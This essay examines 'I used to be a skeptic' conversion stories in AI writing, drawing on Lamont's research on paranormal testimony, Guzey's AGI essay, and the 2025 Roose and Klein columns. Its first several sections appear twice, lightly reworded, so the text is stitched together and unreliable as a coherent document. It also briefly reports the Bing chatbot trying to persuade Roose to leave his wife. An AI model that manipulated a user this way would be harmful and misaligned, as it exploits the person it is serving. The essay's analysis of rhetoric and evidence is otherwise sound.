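# From skeptic to believer: conversion stories in writing about AI

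## What a conversion story is and what "I used to be a skeptic" does

Many people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) explain their beliefs by telling how they came to hold them. They used to doubt that very powerful AI was near, and then something convinced them. Alexey Guzey's essay *Why I believe in AGI (again)* is a short example. Guzey is a blogger who took a job at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in January 2025. The previous September, he had seen a post making fun of an OpenAI model for missing the trivial solution to a logic puzzle, and had laughed along. In April 2025 he came across the post again and gave the puzzle to a newer model, o3, which also got it wrong. When he asked o3 to read the question more carefully, it solved the puzzle. Guzey now thinks that ChatGPT understands what it reads, and that "we are well on the path to building AGI."

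AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Writers disagree about how general an AI must be to qualify. The blog post *AGI is Here* applies the term to any AI just general enough to make the label useful. Guzey doubts that the term means much, since he doesn't consider himself a general intelligence either. So two people who say they now believe in AGI may believe quite different things. The related term "transformative AI" means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive, and it is most useful as a probability by a date, say a 30% chance by 2035.

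Stories like Guzey's follow an old pattern, with religious roots in Augustine and the Puritans. In *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, Lyons, Hasell and colleagues define a conversion narrative as an account of how the speaker came to reject one belief for a different, usually incompatible one. Their experiment concerned Mark Lynas, an environmentalist who came to support genetically modified crops, but they also list people who opposed vaccines and now promote them, former climate skeptics, and former opponents of nuclear power. In "Confessions of a Republican", a 1964 advertisement for President Lyndon Johnson, an actor explained why he was deserting his party. Anyone who tells such a story, on any subject, is a convert, whether or not the new belief is true.

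People can change their minds without telling a conversion story. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) "slop", and two months later he called them "alien tools". The podcast host Wiblin puts the two remarks side by side in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. They show that Karpathy's opinion changed, but a conversion story would also need his own account of how it changed.

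A changed forecast is not a conversion either. Wiblin recorded a video on why many AI experts' timelines had grown longer over the past year, and by the time he published it, opinion had already shifted back toward shorter timelines. Someone who raises their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2030 from 20% to 35% still thinks it unlikely, so they have no abandoned belief to tell a story about.

It also matters which belief the convert adopts. A person can come to think that powerful AI is near without changing their mind about whether it is dangerous, or the other way around. In *The Education of a Doomer* (2026), Fernando Borretti describes going from excitement about AI to extreme concern, but he already took the arrival of AGI for granted when he was an optimist.

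### The usual parts

A full conversion story about AI tends to follow a fixed order. The writer describes an earlier doubt, then an encounter with something that doubt had not prepared them for, such as a conversation with a chatbot or a piece of software that worked the first time. They try to explain it away, fail, and become convinced. They then take on a new duty, perhaps to warn people or to master the tools, and end by appealing to those who still doubt. Many accounts lack a part or two. Guzey appeals to doubters, writing that if his examples don't convince the reader, he doesn't know what would, but he describes hardly any new duty.

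A conversion story persuades mostly through the writer's failed attempts to explain things away. Peter Lamont, a magician and researcher at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *Extraordinary Beliefs* (2013) that to believe something is beyond the ordinary, a person first has to reject the ordinary explanations. The obvious ordinary explanation for a chatbot's good answer is that the answer was in the text it learned from, so Guzey takes care to ask about essays that ChatGPT could not have seen before.

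The method's weakness is that people can only reject the explanations they think of. Lamont opens his book with a man who asks a woman to think of any word and then correctly tells her that it is "kitten". Nobody wrote anything down. A psychologist in the audience ruled out psychological techniques, and a magician said he couldn't explain it. The psychologist was right, but it was still a trick, and the magician was being polite about a colleague's act. A similar worry applies to Guzey's puzzle. Telling a model to read a question more carefully strongly hints that its first answer was wrong, and a doubter could attribute some of o3's success to that hint.

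### The avowal of prior skepticism

Lamont (2007), in *Paranormal Belief and the Avowal of Prior Scepticism*, argues that the opening statement "I used to be a skeptic" helps persuade the audience, though it looks like background. He studies what people say and write about psychics, spirits and mind-reading, where the statement is so common that anyone who has worked in the field knows it. Speakers say, roughly, that they were skeptics until they met a psychic who told them things she could not have known, and that they then realized the paranormal exists.

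People who say they believe in the paranormal can expect listeners to suspect them of being gullible, or of believing because they want to. Skeptics, by contrast, have a reputation for thinking critically and being slow to believe. By saying they used to be skeptics, believers claim that reputation for themselves and answer both suspicions before anyone voices them. Because they changed their minds, they can also claim to be open-minded.

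Lamont's main example is a 1998 biography of Uri Geller, the performer famous for bending spoons by rubbing them. Its author, the journalist Jonathan Margolis, opens by telling readers that they are entitled to know his starting position, which was "considerable skepticism". He lists his earlier skeptical articles about the paranormal and hopes they show that he has "a decently jaundiced eye". By the end he finds the evidence for Geller "utterly compelling". Lamont notes that "jaundiced" is an odd word to choose, since biographers don't normally boast of prejudice. The boast makes sense only because Margolis ends up believing in Geller. If he had decided that Geller was a fraud, admitting a bias against the paranormal at the start would have undermined the book.

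The reviewers then did the same. One repeated that Margolis had started as a skeptic, and added that the reviewer had come to the book with "extreme scepticism" and was now "a convert—well, almost". Another, in the *Jewish Chronicle*, claimed to have come to it as a rationalist and a skeptic before suggesting that science might need radical revision. The reviewers had only read the book and had not seen any spoons bend. Lamont points out that the *Jewish Chronicle* review would be just as coherent without the sentence about being a skeptic, and he takes this as a sign that the sentence is there to protect the claim that follows.

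Lamont found the reviews on Geller's own website, and he notes that psychics' sites often quote clients who say they were skeptical too. He treats this as evidence that claiming past skepticism persuades readers, but it is better evidence that people *think* it does. Lamont interpreted texts and did not measure whether readers believed a claim more when a former skeptic made it.

Spiritualists were already describing themselves as former skeptics in the nineteenth century. In 1877 a prominent spiritualist wrote of being "compelled to believe in Spiritualism" despite "a bitterly opposed state of mind". When the London Dialectical Society, a Victorian debating club, interviewed spiritualists in 1869, many told the same story about themselves or someone else. Mediums also cited their converts' former doubts as proof of their own powers.

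Skeptics tell the story in reverse. About half of the people in Western Europe and America report some paranormal belief, so someone who dismisses it all risks looking narrow-minded. Lamont shows skeptics answering that charge by saying that they once believed. A 1988 book against the paranormal begins with a chapter called "The Reluctant Sceptic", in which the author recalls looking forward to proving the scoffers wrong. The psychologist Susan Blackmore says that after an out-of-body experience she set out to convert closed-minded scientists, but became a skeptic when a few years of careful experiments turned up no psychic phenomena. The magician Paul Daniels told an interviewer that he had once spent hours willing a ping-pong ball to roll.

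Critics of AI can make the same move. In *My relationship with AI is changing*, Turner (2026) complains that his inbox, his social feeds and many of the papers he reads are full of machine-written "slop". He first reminds readers that he has called it stubborn to refuse a useful tool on principle, and says he mostly still thinks so. That makes it harder to dismiss him as someone who never liked computers, though his case is milder than Blackmore's because he hasn't lost his belief in the technology.

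### Stakes, first thoughts and a teapot

Lamont built on work by people who study conversation closely. The social psychologist Jonathan Potter coined the term "stake inoculation" for protecting a claim by denying in advance any motive for making it. *Interest-Talk as Access-Talk* (Whittle, Mueller and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a researcher who wants to study a company and assures the staff that they are not a spy sent by a competitor. The Open University's course *Themes in discourse research* retells a subtler example from Potter. When an interviewer asked Princess Diana about her part in Andrew Morton's book on her marriage, she twice said "I dunno". She said it just where a listener might suspect a planned campaign against Prince Charles, and the vagueness made it seem that she had never thought the matter through.

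Potter also counted claims of initial skepticism as stake inoculation. The reasoning is that if the facts overcame my doubts, they must be strong, and I can't have been hoping for them. Lamont accepts this but adds that in arguments about the paranormal, "sceptic" names one of the two sides. Margolis therefore admits to a bias, but one against the conclusion he reached. "Skeptic" also names a side in the long-running dispute about AI.

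Admitting to a bias toward one's own conclusion, by contrast, puts the speaker at a disadvantage. Whittle and colleagues use the term "stake confession" for openly stating what one stands to gain, as when a researcher says that they need the data for a PhD. Guzey does this when he tells readers about his job at OpenAI. Because this gives them a reason to discount what he says, it should make them think better of his candor.

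The conversation analyst Gail Jefferson examined the pattern "At first I thought... but then I realized" in *At first I thought* (2004), which had circulated as a manuscript since 1984. A person who has heard gunfire might say that at first they took it for a car backfiring. The wrong first guess is worth reporting because any normal person would make it, and it shows that the speaker doesn't go around expecting gunfire.

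The sociologist Robin Wooffitt described a companion to it in *I was just doing X ... when Y* (1991). People who report a paranormal experience very often mention something trivial they were doing just before. In Wooffitt's doctoral thesis, *(Telling) Tales of the Unexpected*, a man is going through the kitchen doorway with a teapot in his hand when an invisible presence jams him against the doorpost. A widow is just looking at her husband's coffin when she sees him standing beside it. The pattern also appears outside paranormal stories. In 1899 a psychologist asked people how they had heard of Abraham Lincoln's assassination thirty-three years earlier, and one answered that she was standing by the stove getting dinner when her husband came in and told her.

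Wooffitt thinks speakers choose details like the stove to show that an ordinary person was having an ordinary day when the strange thing happened, though the memories needn't be false. Another explanation is that shock makes the brain record everything at once, including trivia, but he thinks this can't fully explain such details. One woman told him that she was sitting in bed, getting ready to go to sleep, when she decided to write to a friend and congratulate her on her daughter's engagement. She learned only later that no engagement had yet been announced. Nothing shocking happened that night to set off a special recording, yet she still mentioned the bed. Another speaker said that he "musta bin" dozing "or something", which sounds as if he was supplying a detail he knew the story ought to have.

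Guzey's essay has both patterns. He laughed at the puzzle at first, as everybody did, and then started thinking. He had merely stumbled on the old post again when he wondered how a newer model would do.

### What happened and what it meant

Jefferson and Wooffitt mostly studied how speakers get a listener to accept that a strange event took place. Lamont noticed that often nobody disputes the event. Many people have watched Geller's spoons bend on television, and even his fiercest critics agree that he bends them. They deny only that he has paranormal powers. One witness in the Margolis biography thought Geller was just an old magician until a key bent in the witness's own hand. The witness insists that Geller could not have done it by trickery, and doesn't try to prove that the key bent.

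Most AI conversion stories are arguments of this sort. A doubter can accept every event in Guzey's essay (o3 failed the puzzle, Guzey told it to read more carefully, and then it succeeded) and still dispute that this amounts to understanding. Guzey remarks on how differently he now reads the same evidence. He first saved the puzzle as an example of how stupid ChatGPT was, and eight months later he saw it as an example of how smart it was. He also used to laugh every time he saw ChatGPT's famous blunder of saying that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Now he points out that 9.11 does come after 9.9 in software versions and numbered book sections, so the model may only have guessed the wrong context.

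Karpathy's reversal is less clean because new models came out between his two remarks, so the thing he was judging had changed. In other accounts, the event itself is in doubt because the writer reports a private conversation or a demonstration that readers can't check. But when everyone agrees on what happened, the convert's honesty matters very little. Readers need to know whether the convert would have spotted an ordinary explanation if there was one. "I used to be a skeptic" addresses that worry, which I think is why it turns up so often in writing about AI.

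## What a conversion story is and what "I used to be a skeptic" does

Many people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) explain their beliefs by telling how they came to hold them. They used to doubt that very powerful AI was near, and then something convinced them. Alexey Guzey's essay *Why I believe in AGI (again)* is a short example. Guzey is a blogger who took a job at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in January 2025. In September 2024 he had seen a post making fun of an OpenAI model for missing the trivial solution to a logic puzzle, and had laughed along. In April 2025 he saw the post again and gave the puzzle to a newer model, o3, which also got it wrong. Then he asked o3 to read the question more carefully, and it solved the puzzle. Guzey now thinks that ChatGPT understands what it reads, and that "we are well on the path to building AGI."

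AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Some writers use a lower standard. The blog post *AGI is Here* counts any AI that is just general enough for the label to be useful. Guzey doubts that the term means much, since he doesn't consider himself a general intelligence either. So two people who say they now believe in AGI may believe quite different things. The related term "transformative AI" means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive, and it is most useful when given as a probability by a date, such as a 30% chance by 2035.

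Stories like Guzey's follow an old pattern, with religious roots in Augustine and the Puritans. *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, by Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, defines a conversion narrative as an account of how the speaker came to reject one belief for another, usually incompatible one. Its experiment concerned Mark Lynas, an environmentalist who came to support genetically modified crops, but the paper also lists former vaccine opponents who now promote vaccines, former climate skeptics, and former opponents of nuclear power. In "Confessions of a Republican", a 1964 advertisement for President Lyndon Johnson, an actor explained why he was deserting his party. A person who tells such a story is a convert, whatever the subject and whether or not the new belief is true.

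People can change their minds without telling a conversion story. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) "slop", and two months later he called them "alien tools". In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Wiblin sets the two remarks side by side. The remarks alone show only that Karpathy's opinion changed. A conversion story would need his own account of how it changed.

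A changed forecast isn't a conversion either. Wiblin recorded a video on why many AI experts' timelines had grown longer over the past year, and by the time he published it the mood had already swung back toward shorter ones. Someone who raises their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2030 from 20% to 35% still thinks it unlikely, so they have no abandoned belief to tell a story about.

It also matters which belief the convert has taken up. A person can convert to the view that powerful AI is near, or to the view that it is dangerous, without converting to both. In *The Education of a Doomer* (2026), Fernando Borretti describes going from excitement about AI to extreme concern, but he already took the arrival of AGI for granted when he was an optimist.

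### The usual parts

A full conversion story about AI tends to follow a fixed order. The writer describes an earlier doubt, then an encounter with something the doubt had not prepared them for, such as a conversation with a chatbot or a piece of software that worked the first time. They try to explain it away, fail, and become convinced. They then take on a new duty, perhaps to warn people or to master the tools, and end by appealing to those who still doubt. Many accounts lack a part or two. Guzey makes the appeal, writing that if his examples don't convince the reader, he doesn't know what would, but he takes on hardly any duty.

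A conversion story persuades mainly by describing the skeptic's failed attempts to explain things away. Peter Lamont, a magician and researcher at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *Extraordinary Beliefs* (2013) that people have to reject the ordinary explanations for something before they can believe it is beyond the ordinary. Guzey does this with some care. The obvious ordinary explanation for a chatbot's good answer is that the answer was in the text it learned from, so he picks questions about essays that could not have been in that text.

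The method is weak because a person can reject only the explanations they think of. Lamont opens his book with a man who asks a woman to think of any word and then tells her, correctly, that it is "kitten". Nobody wrote anything down. A psychologist in the audience ruled out psychological techniques, and a magician said he couldn't explain it, but it was a trick. The psychologist was right that it didn't depend on psychology, and the magician was being polite about a colleague's act. Guzey's puzzle has a similar problem. Telling a model to read a question more carefully is a strong hint that its first answer was wrong, so a doubter could attribute some of o3's success to the hint.

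### The avowal of prior skepticism

Lamont (2007), in *Paranormal Belief and the Avowal of Prior Scepticism*, argues that the opening statement "I used to be a skeptic" helps persuade the audience, even though it looks like background. He studies what people say and write about psychics, spirits and mind-reading, where the statement is common and familiar to anyone who has worked in the field. It goes roughly like this: I was a skeptic, but I met a psychic who told me things she could not have known, and I realized that the paranormal exists after all.

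People who say they believe in the paranormal can expect listeners to suspect them of being gullible or of believing because they want to. Skeptics have a reputation for thinking critically and being slow to believe, so a speaker who claims to have been a skeptic answers both suspicions before anyone voices them. Because they later changed their mind, the speaker can also claim to be open-minded.

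Lamont's main example is a 1998 biography of Uri Geller, the performer famous for bending spoons. Its author, the journalist Jonathan Margolis, begins by telling readers that they are entitled to know his starting position, which was "considerable skepticism". He lists earlier articles in which he had been skeptical about the paranormal and hopes to have shown that he has "a decently jaundiced eye". By the end he finds the evidence for Geller "utterly compelling". Lamont notices that "jaundiced" is an odd word to choose, since biographers don't normally boast of prejudice. The boast makes sense only because Margolis ended up convinced. If he had decided that Geller was a fraud, admitting a bias against the paranormal at the start would have undermined the book.

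The reviewers then did the same thing. One repeated that Margolis had started as a skeptic, and described coming to the book with "extreme scepticism" and now being "a convert—well, almost". Another, in the *Jewish Chronicle*, claimed to have come to it as a rationalist and a skeptic before suggesting that science might need radical revision. Both were responding to a book, not to a spoon they had seen bend. Lamont points out that the *Jewish Chronicle* review would have been just as coherent without the sentence about being a skeptic, and he takes this as a sign that the sentence is there to protect the claim that follows.

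Lamont found the reviews on Geller's own website, and he notes that psychics' sites often quote clients who say they were skeptical too. He treats this as evidence that the rhetorical device works, though it is better evidence that people think it works. Lamont interpreted texts and did not measure whether readers believed a claim more when a former skeptic made it.

Spiritualists were already telling stories of former skepticism in the nineteenth century. In 1877 a prominent spiritualist wrote of being "compelled to believe in Spiritualism" despite "a bitterly opposed state of mind". When the London Dialectical Society interviewed spiritualists in 1869, many of them described themselves or somebody else as a former skeptic. Mediums also cited their converts' former doubts as proof of their own powers.

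Skeptics tell the story in reverse, saying that they once believed. About half of the people in Western Europe and America report some paranormal belief, so someone who dismisses it all risks looking narrow-minded, and Lamont shows skeptics using these stories to answer that charge. A 1988 book against the paranormal has an introduction called "The Reluctant Sceptic", in which the author recalls looking forward to proving the scoffers wrong. The psychologist Susan Blackmore says an out-of-body experience sent her on a crusade against closed-minded scientists, but she found no psychic phenomena in a few years of careful experiments and became a skeptic. The magician Paul Daniels told an interviewer that he had once spent hours willing a ping-pong ball to roll.

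Critics of AI can make the same move. Turner (2026), in *My relationship with AI is changing*, complains that his inboxes, his social feeds and many of the papers he reads are full of AI-written "slop". Before complaining, he reminds readers that he has called it stubborn to refuse a useful tool on principle, and says he mostly still thinks so. His case is milder than Blackmore's because he still believes in the technology, but the reminder makes it harder to dismiss him as someone who never liked the tools.

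### Stakes, first thoughts and a teapot

Lamont was building on work by people who study talk closely. The social psychologist Jonathan Potter uses the term "stake inoculation" for protecting a claim by denying in advance that one had a motive for making it. *Interest-Talk as Access-Talk* (Whittle, Mueller and colleagues, 2014) gives the blunt example of a researcher who wants to study a company and assures the staff that they are not a competitor's spy. The Open University's course *Themes in discourse research* retells a subtler example from Potter. When an interviewer asked Princess Diana about her part in Andrew Morton's book about her, she twice said "I dunno", just where a listener might suspect a planned campaign against Prince Charles. The vagueness made her seem never to have thought the matter through.

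Potter counted claims of initial skepticism as stake inoculation too. The reasoning is that if the facts overcame my doubts, they must be strong, and I can't have been hoping for them. Lamont accepts this but notes that in arguments about the paranormal, a "sceptic" is on one of the two sides. Margolis therefore admits to a bias, but one against the conclusion he reached. The same applies to AI, where skeptics are also one side in a long-running quarrel.

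A speaker who admits to a bias toward their conclusion, by contrast, risks weakening their case. Whittle and colleagues call openly stating what one stands to gain a "stake confession", as when a researcher says that they need the data for a PhD. Guzey makes such a confession when he tells readers about his job at OpenAI. This gives them reason to discount his conclusion, but also to trust his candor.

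Two other devices concern how people describe the moment itself. In *At first I thought* (2004), which had circulated as a manuscript since 1984, the conversation analyst Gail Jefferson examined the pattern "At first I thought... but then I realized". Someone who has heard gunfire might say that they first thought it was a car backfiring. The wrong guess is worth reporting because any normal person would make it, and it shows that the speaker doesn't go around expecting gunfire.

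The sociologist Robin Wooffitt described a related pattern in *I was just doing X ... when Y* (1991). People who report a paranormal experience very often mention something trivial they were doing just before it. In Wooffitt's doctoral thesis, *(Telling) Tales of the Unexpected*, a man says he was going through the kitchen doorway with a teapot in his hand when an invisible presence jammed him against the doorpost. A widow says she was just looking at her husband's coffin when she saw him standing beside it. The pattern also appears outside paranormal accounts. In a study from 1899, people recalled how they had heard of Abraham Lincoln's assassination more than thirty years earlier, and one said she was standing by the stove getting dinner when her husband came in and told her.

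Wooffitt thinks shock can't fully explain why people remember details like the stove. The idea is that shock makes the brain record everything at once, including trivia. But one woman in his recordings was sitting in bed when she decided to write to a friend to congratulate her on her daughter's engagement, and she learned only later that the daughter had not yet announced one. Nothing shocking happened that night, yet she still mentioned the bed. Another speaker said that he "musta bin" dozing "or something", which sounds as if he was supplying a detail he knew the story ought to have. The memories needn't be false, but speakers choose such details to show that an ordinary person was having an ordinary day when the strange thing happened.

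Guzey's essay has both patterns. He laughed at the puzzle at first, then started thinking. He had stumbled on the old post again when he wondered how a newer model would do.

### What happened and what it meant

Jefferson and Wooffitt mostly studied how speakers get a listener to accept that a strange event took place. Lamont saw that often nobody disputes the event. Many people have watched Geller's spoons bend, and his critics agree that he bends them. They deny only that he has paranormal powers. One witness in the Margolis biography thought Geller was just an old magician until a key bent in the witness's own hand. The witness doesn't try to prove that the key bent, but insists that Geller could not have done it by trickery.

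Most AI conversion stories are arguments of this sort. A doubter can accept that o3 failed Guzey's puzzle and then succeeded after Guzey told it to read more carefully, but still dispute whether this amounts to understanding. Guzey himself remarks that he now interprets the same evidence differently. He first saved the puzzle as an example of how stupid ChatGPT was, and eight months later it had become an example of how smart it was. He also used to laugh every time at ChatGPT's famous blunder of saying that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Now he points out that 9.11 does come after 9.9 in software versions and numbered book sections, so the model may only have guessed the wrong context.

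Karpathy's reversal is less clear-cut, because new models came out between his two remarks and what he was judging had changed. In other accounts, the event itself is in doubt, because the writer reports a private conversation or a demonstration that readers can't check. But when everyone agrees on what happened, the convert's honesty settles very little. Readers need to know whether the convert would have noticed an ordinary explanation if there was one, and "I used to be a skeptic" addresses that worry.

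AI conversion stories resemble stories about spoon-bending, but their claims can be easier to check. A séance happened once and only the people in the room saw it, while anybody can give a chatbot Guzey's puzzle, change the wording and see what it does. Some of what AI converts report is also clearly true. Wiblin notes that models now complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day, and this doesn't depend on what the person reporting it used to believe.

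The claim to have been a skeptic may also be true, as Lamont says. Someone who really did doubt and then changed their mind has hardly any other way to say so. The psychologist James Alcock had hinted in 1981 that believers who talk this way were never very skeptical. Lamont replies that if such statements are empty, it is hard to see why anyone should trust psychologists' questionnaires in which people report their beliefs, but if they are accurate, skeptics and believers can't be the two different types of people that much of the research assumes.

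The device also doesn't count against the belief it accompanies. Margolis used it to vouch for Geller's powers, and Blackmore used the reverse, a story of going from believer to skeptic, to reject such powers altogether. Although they can't both be right, one of them may well be.

Readers can at least ask how deep the doubt went. Margolis could point to old articles, and Guzey spent 2024 collecting ChatGPT's failures. But Guzey also says that he had believed in AGI before, and that he had "basically a nervous breakdown" after OpenAI fired him in late 2023. During that time, he says, the only AI news he would look at was news that AGI wasn't happening. Lamont raises the possibility of a "believer-in-waiting", whose belief is dormant until something triggers it. Guzey comes close to describing himself that way, and his title includes the word "again".

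## Two New York Times columnists in March 2025: Kevin Roose and Ezra Klein

In March 2025 two columnists at the *New York Times*, which has a much larger audience than Guzey's blog, said that AGI was close. On March 4, Ezra Klein published "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", an interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. Ten days later the technology columnist Kevin Roose published "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready."

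Roose told readers what he himself believed, while Klein mostly reported what other people had told him. To judge the two pieces as evidence, a reader therefore has to look into Roose's history and Klein's sources.

### How much had Roose doubted?

Roose wrote in his column that he had "come to believe" that what is happening in AI "is bigger than most people understand." The interviewer in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025) with the technology critic Max Read sums up the column as a warning that practically everyone was underestimating AGI. Roose's words don't show that he ever thought the opposite, although "come to believe" sounds like something a convert would say. People can also come to believe something after ignoring it or half believing it for years.

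His older work suggests that he didn't. In *We need to talk about how good A.I. is getting*, Roose (2022) told *Times* readers that AI was in a golden age of progress and that it was time to take its potential and risks seriously. The 2025 column has much the same message, with AGI added. Uri Geller's biographer, by contrast, had old skeptical articles to cite.

Roose had already told readers to take AI seriously when, in February 2023, he published an account of a conversation in which the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine tried to get him to leave his wife. A chatbot's alarming behavior is also a better reason to worry about AI than to expect AGI within a few years, so the conversation doesn't explain a conversion well, though it could easily be told as the turning point of one.

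Roose's column resembles a conversion story in that he professes a belief, takes on the duty of warning people, and appeals to those who haven't caught up. But it isn't one, because the earlier disbelief is missing. His view does seem to have moved from "AI deserves attention" to "AGI is coming", but that is more like a forecaster raising an estimate than like Susan Blackmore giving up her belief in psychic powers.

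The column's web address includes "why I'm feeling the AGI", which uses a slang phrase common among people in AI. In his newsletter that month, Read quoted an earlier post in which Roose said that the mood around him had shifted and that people at parties had asked him "are you feeling the AGI?" twice in one month. The people Roose reported on had been asking whether he shared their belief, and in March he used their phrase to tell *Times* readers that he did.

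Defector's *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose* gives a much more hostile account of Roose's history, portraying him as a serial enthusiast who promoted cryptocurrency and NFTs (tradable digital tokens, often attached to pictures) before he turned to AI. The essay explains this by theorizing that some people treat every opinion as a bet on who will win. By this theory, Roose has bet on the rich and powerful men behind AI and expects their victory to prove him right about everything.

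This is a guess about what goes on in another man's head, and the essay doesn't test it. The complaint about his record is more useful. Someone who was keen on the last few technologies can't claim a skeptic's reputation. In the CJR interview Read says he would love to see a prominent believer explain why AI will keep its promises when crypto didn't. Klein had only asserted it: "It's not web3. It's not vaporware." (Web3 was a plan to rebuild the internet around crypto.)

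In December 2024, Casey Newton, who hosted the podcast *Hard Fork* with Roose, published *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* in Platformer. He pointed out that 300 million people were using ChatGPT every week and listed things AI had done that year, from detecting tuberculosis in a patient's voice to piecing together fragments of the epic of Gilgamesh. Newton adds one or two such stories a week to a file, which he credits more than anything else for his conclusion that AI will transform human life. He describes no dramatic encounter. Some items come from organizations with a reason to boast, such as a bank that says AI halved its customers' losses from scams, but readers can look up each item, which they can't do with a writer's feeling about AI.

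### Klein's visitors

Klein's evidence is what other people told him. The Marketing AI Institute's summary of the interview quotes him describing a "strange experience" over the previous couple of months, in which "person after person" from AI labs and from government came to him to say that AGI was about to arrive. According to CJR, they expected it in two or three years. Buchanan thought it would probably come during Donald Trump's second term.

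Klein's own claims were more careful. He thought there was "a good chance" that people would look back on AI as the thing that mattered in this era, and he listed what nobody knew, including how labor markets would respond and which country would get there first. He was firmer with the doubters in his audience, saying that those who had been telling themselves "this isn't coming" ought to question that.

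"Telling yourself" suggests that doubters doubt because it makes them feel better, and Newton's title makes the same suggestion openly with the words "phony comforts". Believers use stake inoculation to protect themselves from this kind of suspicion, while Klein and Newton direct the suspicion at skeptics. It may be fair to some skeptics, but it has no bearing on whether AGI is close.

Klein mentioned one test of his own, in which he asked OpenAI's Deep Research about the tension between Madison's constitutional system and today's polarized national parties. The tool searches the web and writes reports. Within minutes it produced one that he rated at least as good as the median report his own teams could have produced in days. Klein has run such teams, so he is better able than most people to make that comparison.

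Read suspected that the report format had impressed Klein. He quoted the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who thought that people had once been wowed by chatbots' fluent conversation and were now being wowed by reports that looked authoritative, while underestimating how hard it is to check the facts in a ten-page paper. Read also noted in a footnote that Klein's first example was of AI replacing people who work for him, not Klein himself.

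### What insiders' word is worth

Read objects to the testimony mainly because people in the industry "have been whispering stuff like this for years". He argues that even the smartest of them now have little credibility on timelines.

The visits are evidence that AGI is near only to the extent that they are more likely if it is near than if it isn't. Suppose a reader thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving within three years, and that Klein would have a 90% chance of getting these visits if it were that close. If he had only a 10% chance of getting them otherwise, the reader should raise the 30% estimate to about 79%. If people in AI talk like this most of the time, so that he had a 60% chance of getting them otherwise, the reader should raise it only to about 39%. These numbers are invented, but Klein and Read are in effect arguing about whether the chance of such visits when AGI isn't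 near is closer to 10% or to 60%.

It also matters how the visitors came to be there. Timothy B. Lee, who used to work for Klein, writes in Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* that Buchanan had been trying to convince journalists, policymakers and anyone else who would listen to take the possibility of transformative AI more seriously. If Buchanan believed it, he was right to tell people. But when some visitors are campaigning, the number who approach a famous columnist partly reflects the campaigning. People in labs and government also talk to each other, so ten visitors who picked up the same rumor provide little more evidence than one.

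Klein's best answer to Read is that the talk of AGI being close was new to him. If insiders always say this, their saying so means little, but if many more of them suddenly say it, or they suddenly expect AGI sooner, the change needs an explanation. A breakthrough inside the labs would explain it, but so would a fundraising round or a lot of people reading the same forecast. Read accepts that AI had also changed in ways the public could see. Models had become much more reliable since 2022, many now gave sources that users could check, and people with no stake in AI were finding real uses for it. Read used it to transcribe recordings and to find words on the tip of his tongue.

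Klein pressed Buchanan on why nobody in the administration seemed to have planned for the upheaval that AGI would bring. To one commenter under Read's newsletter, the obvious answer was that none of them really believed it was coming. Governments often fail to prepare for things they do expect, so that conclusion is too quick. Still, what people do about a belief is some evidence of how firmly they hold it, and readers can't judge Klein's unnamed visitors this way.

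The best defense of both columnists is that insiders know the most about AI, whatever their interests. People who work at OpenAI or Anthropic see models before the public does. Newton distinguishes "external critics", who post about AI on social networks and in newsletters, from "internal critics", who build or study it. He says the external critics think AI is fake, while the internal critics think it is real and dangerous. In his view, skeptics are "staring at the floor" of what AI can do while the people building it improve its best capabilities.

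Newton reached this view after the Curve, a conference in Berkeley where engineers, safety researchers and policy people discussed questions such as when to expect AGI. He found a lot of existential dread there and didn't think he heard anyone say that development should speed up. Roose also attended, a few months before his column, so two of the best-known journalists making this case had spent the same weekend listening to the same people. They may well have learned a lot there, but readers shouldn't treat their views as independent.

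The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big AI companies, rejects the idea that insiders deserve extra trust when they call AI dangerous, seemingly against their own interest. It argues that warnings of catastrophe, like boasts, make AI look all-powerful and help bring in users and investment. This is plausible when the warning comes from a chief executive. It is harder to believe when it comes from an academic safety researcher with nothing to sell, and Newton's internal critics include both.

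Insiders also disagreed with each other. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, the psychologist Gary Marcus complains that Newton, who had made him the skeptics' main representative, gave little thought to Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. Both had deep inside access, and according to Marcus both had recently reached conclusions like his about the limits of language models.

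AI Now cites a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers by their professional association, published in the same month as the two columns. Of those surveyed, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most people would call these researchers insiders too, because they know how the technology works, though many of them would not have seen the leading labs' unreleased work.

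People in a lab are the best witnesses on whether the newest model can write a working program, and outsiders can usually check the claim once the model is out. But Klein relied on insiders mostly for the date, and their advantage is much smaller in predicting what will exist in three years, because that depends on problems nobody has solved yet.

### What "AGI" means and who gains from it

Read wishes journalists would stop using the term AGI. He says people use it for anything from a science-fiction apocalypse to a very good new chatbot, and that no accepted test would show it had arrived. Buchanan defined it for Klein as a system that can do "almost any cognitive task a human can do", which Read finds nearly circular. CJR's own definition is much stricter, since it requires AGI to match or exceed humans at *any* cognitive task.

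The confusion persisted in October 2026. Although chatbots had been writing recipes for years, the blurb for KQED's *Tech Writer Kevin Roose on the Trillion-Dollar Sprint* (2026), a radio program about Roose's new book, said that ordinary AI finds you a recipe, whereas AGI "can write its own recipe", draft a contract by itself and drive the car.

If Klein's visitors each had a different thing in mind, then "person after person" may not have been agreeing. Klein could reply that a vague warning can still be worth heeding. If ten people say a big storm is coming, the town should get ready even if they disagree about what counts as big. But preparing requires knowing roughly what is coming, and people would prepare quite differently for software that does office work than for a machine that outthinks everyone.

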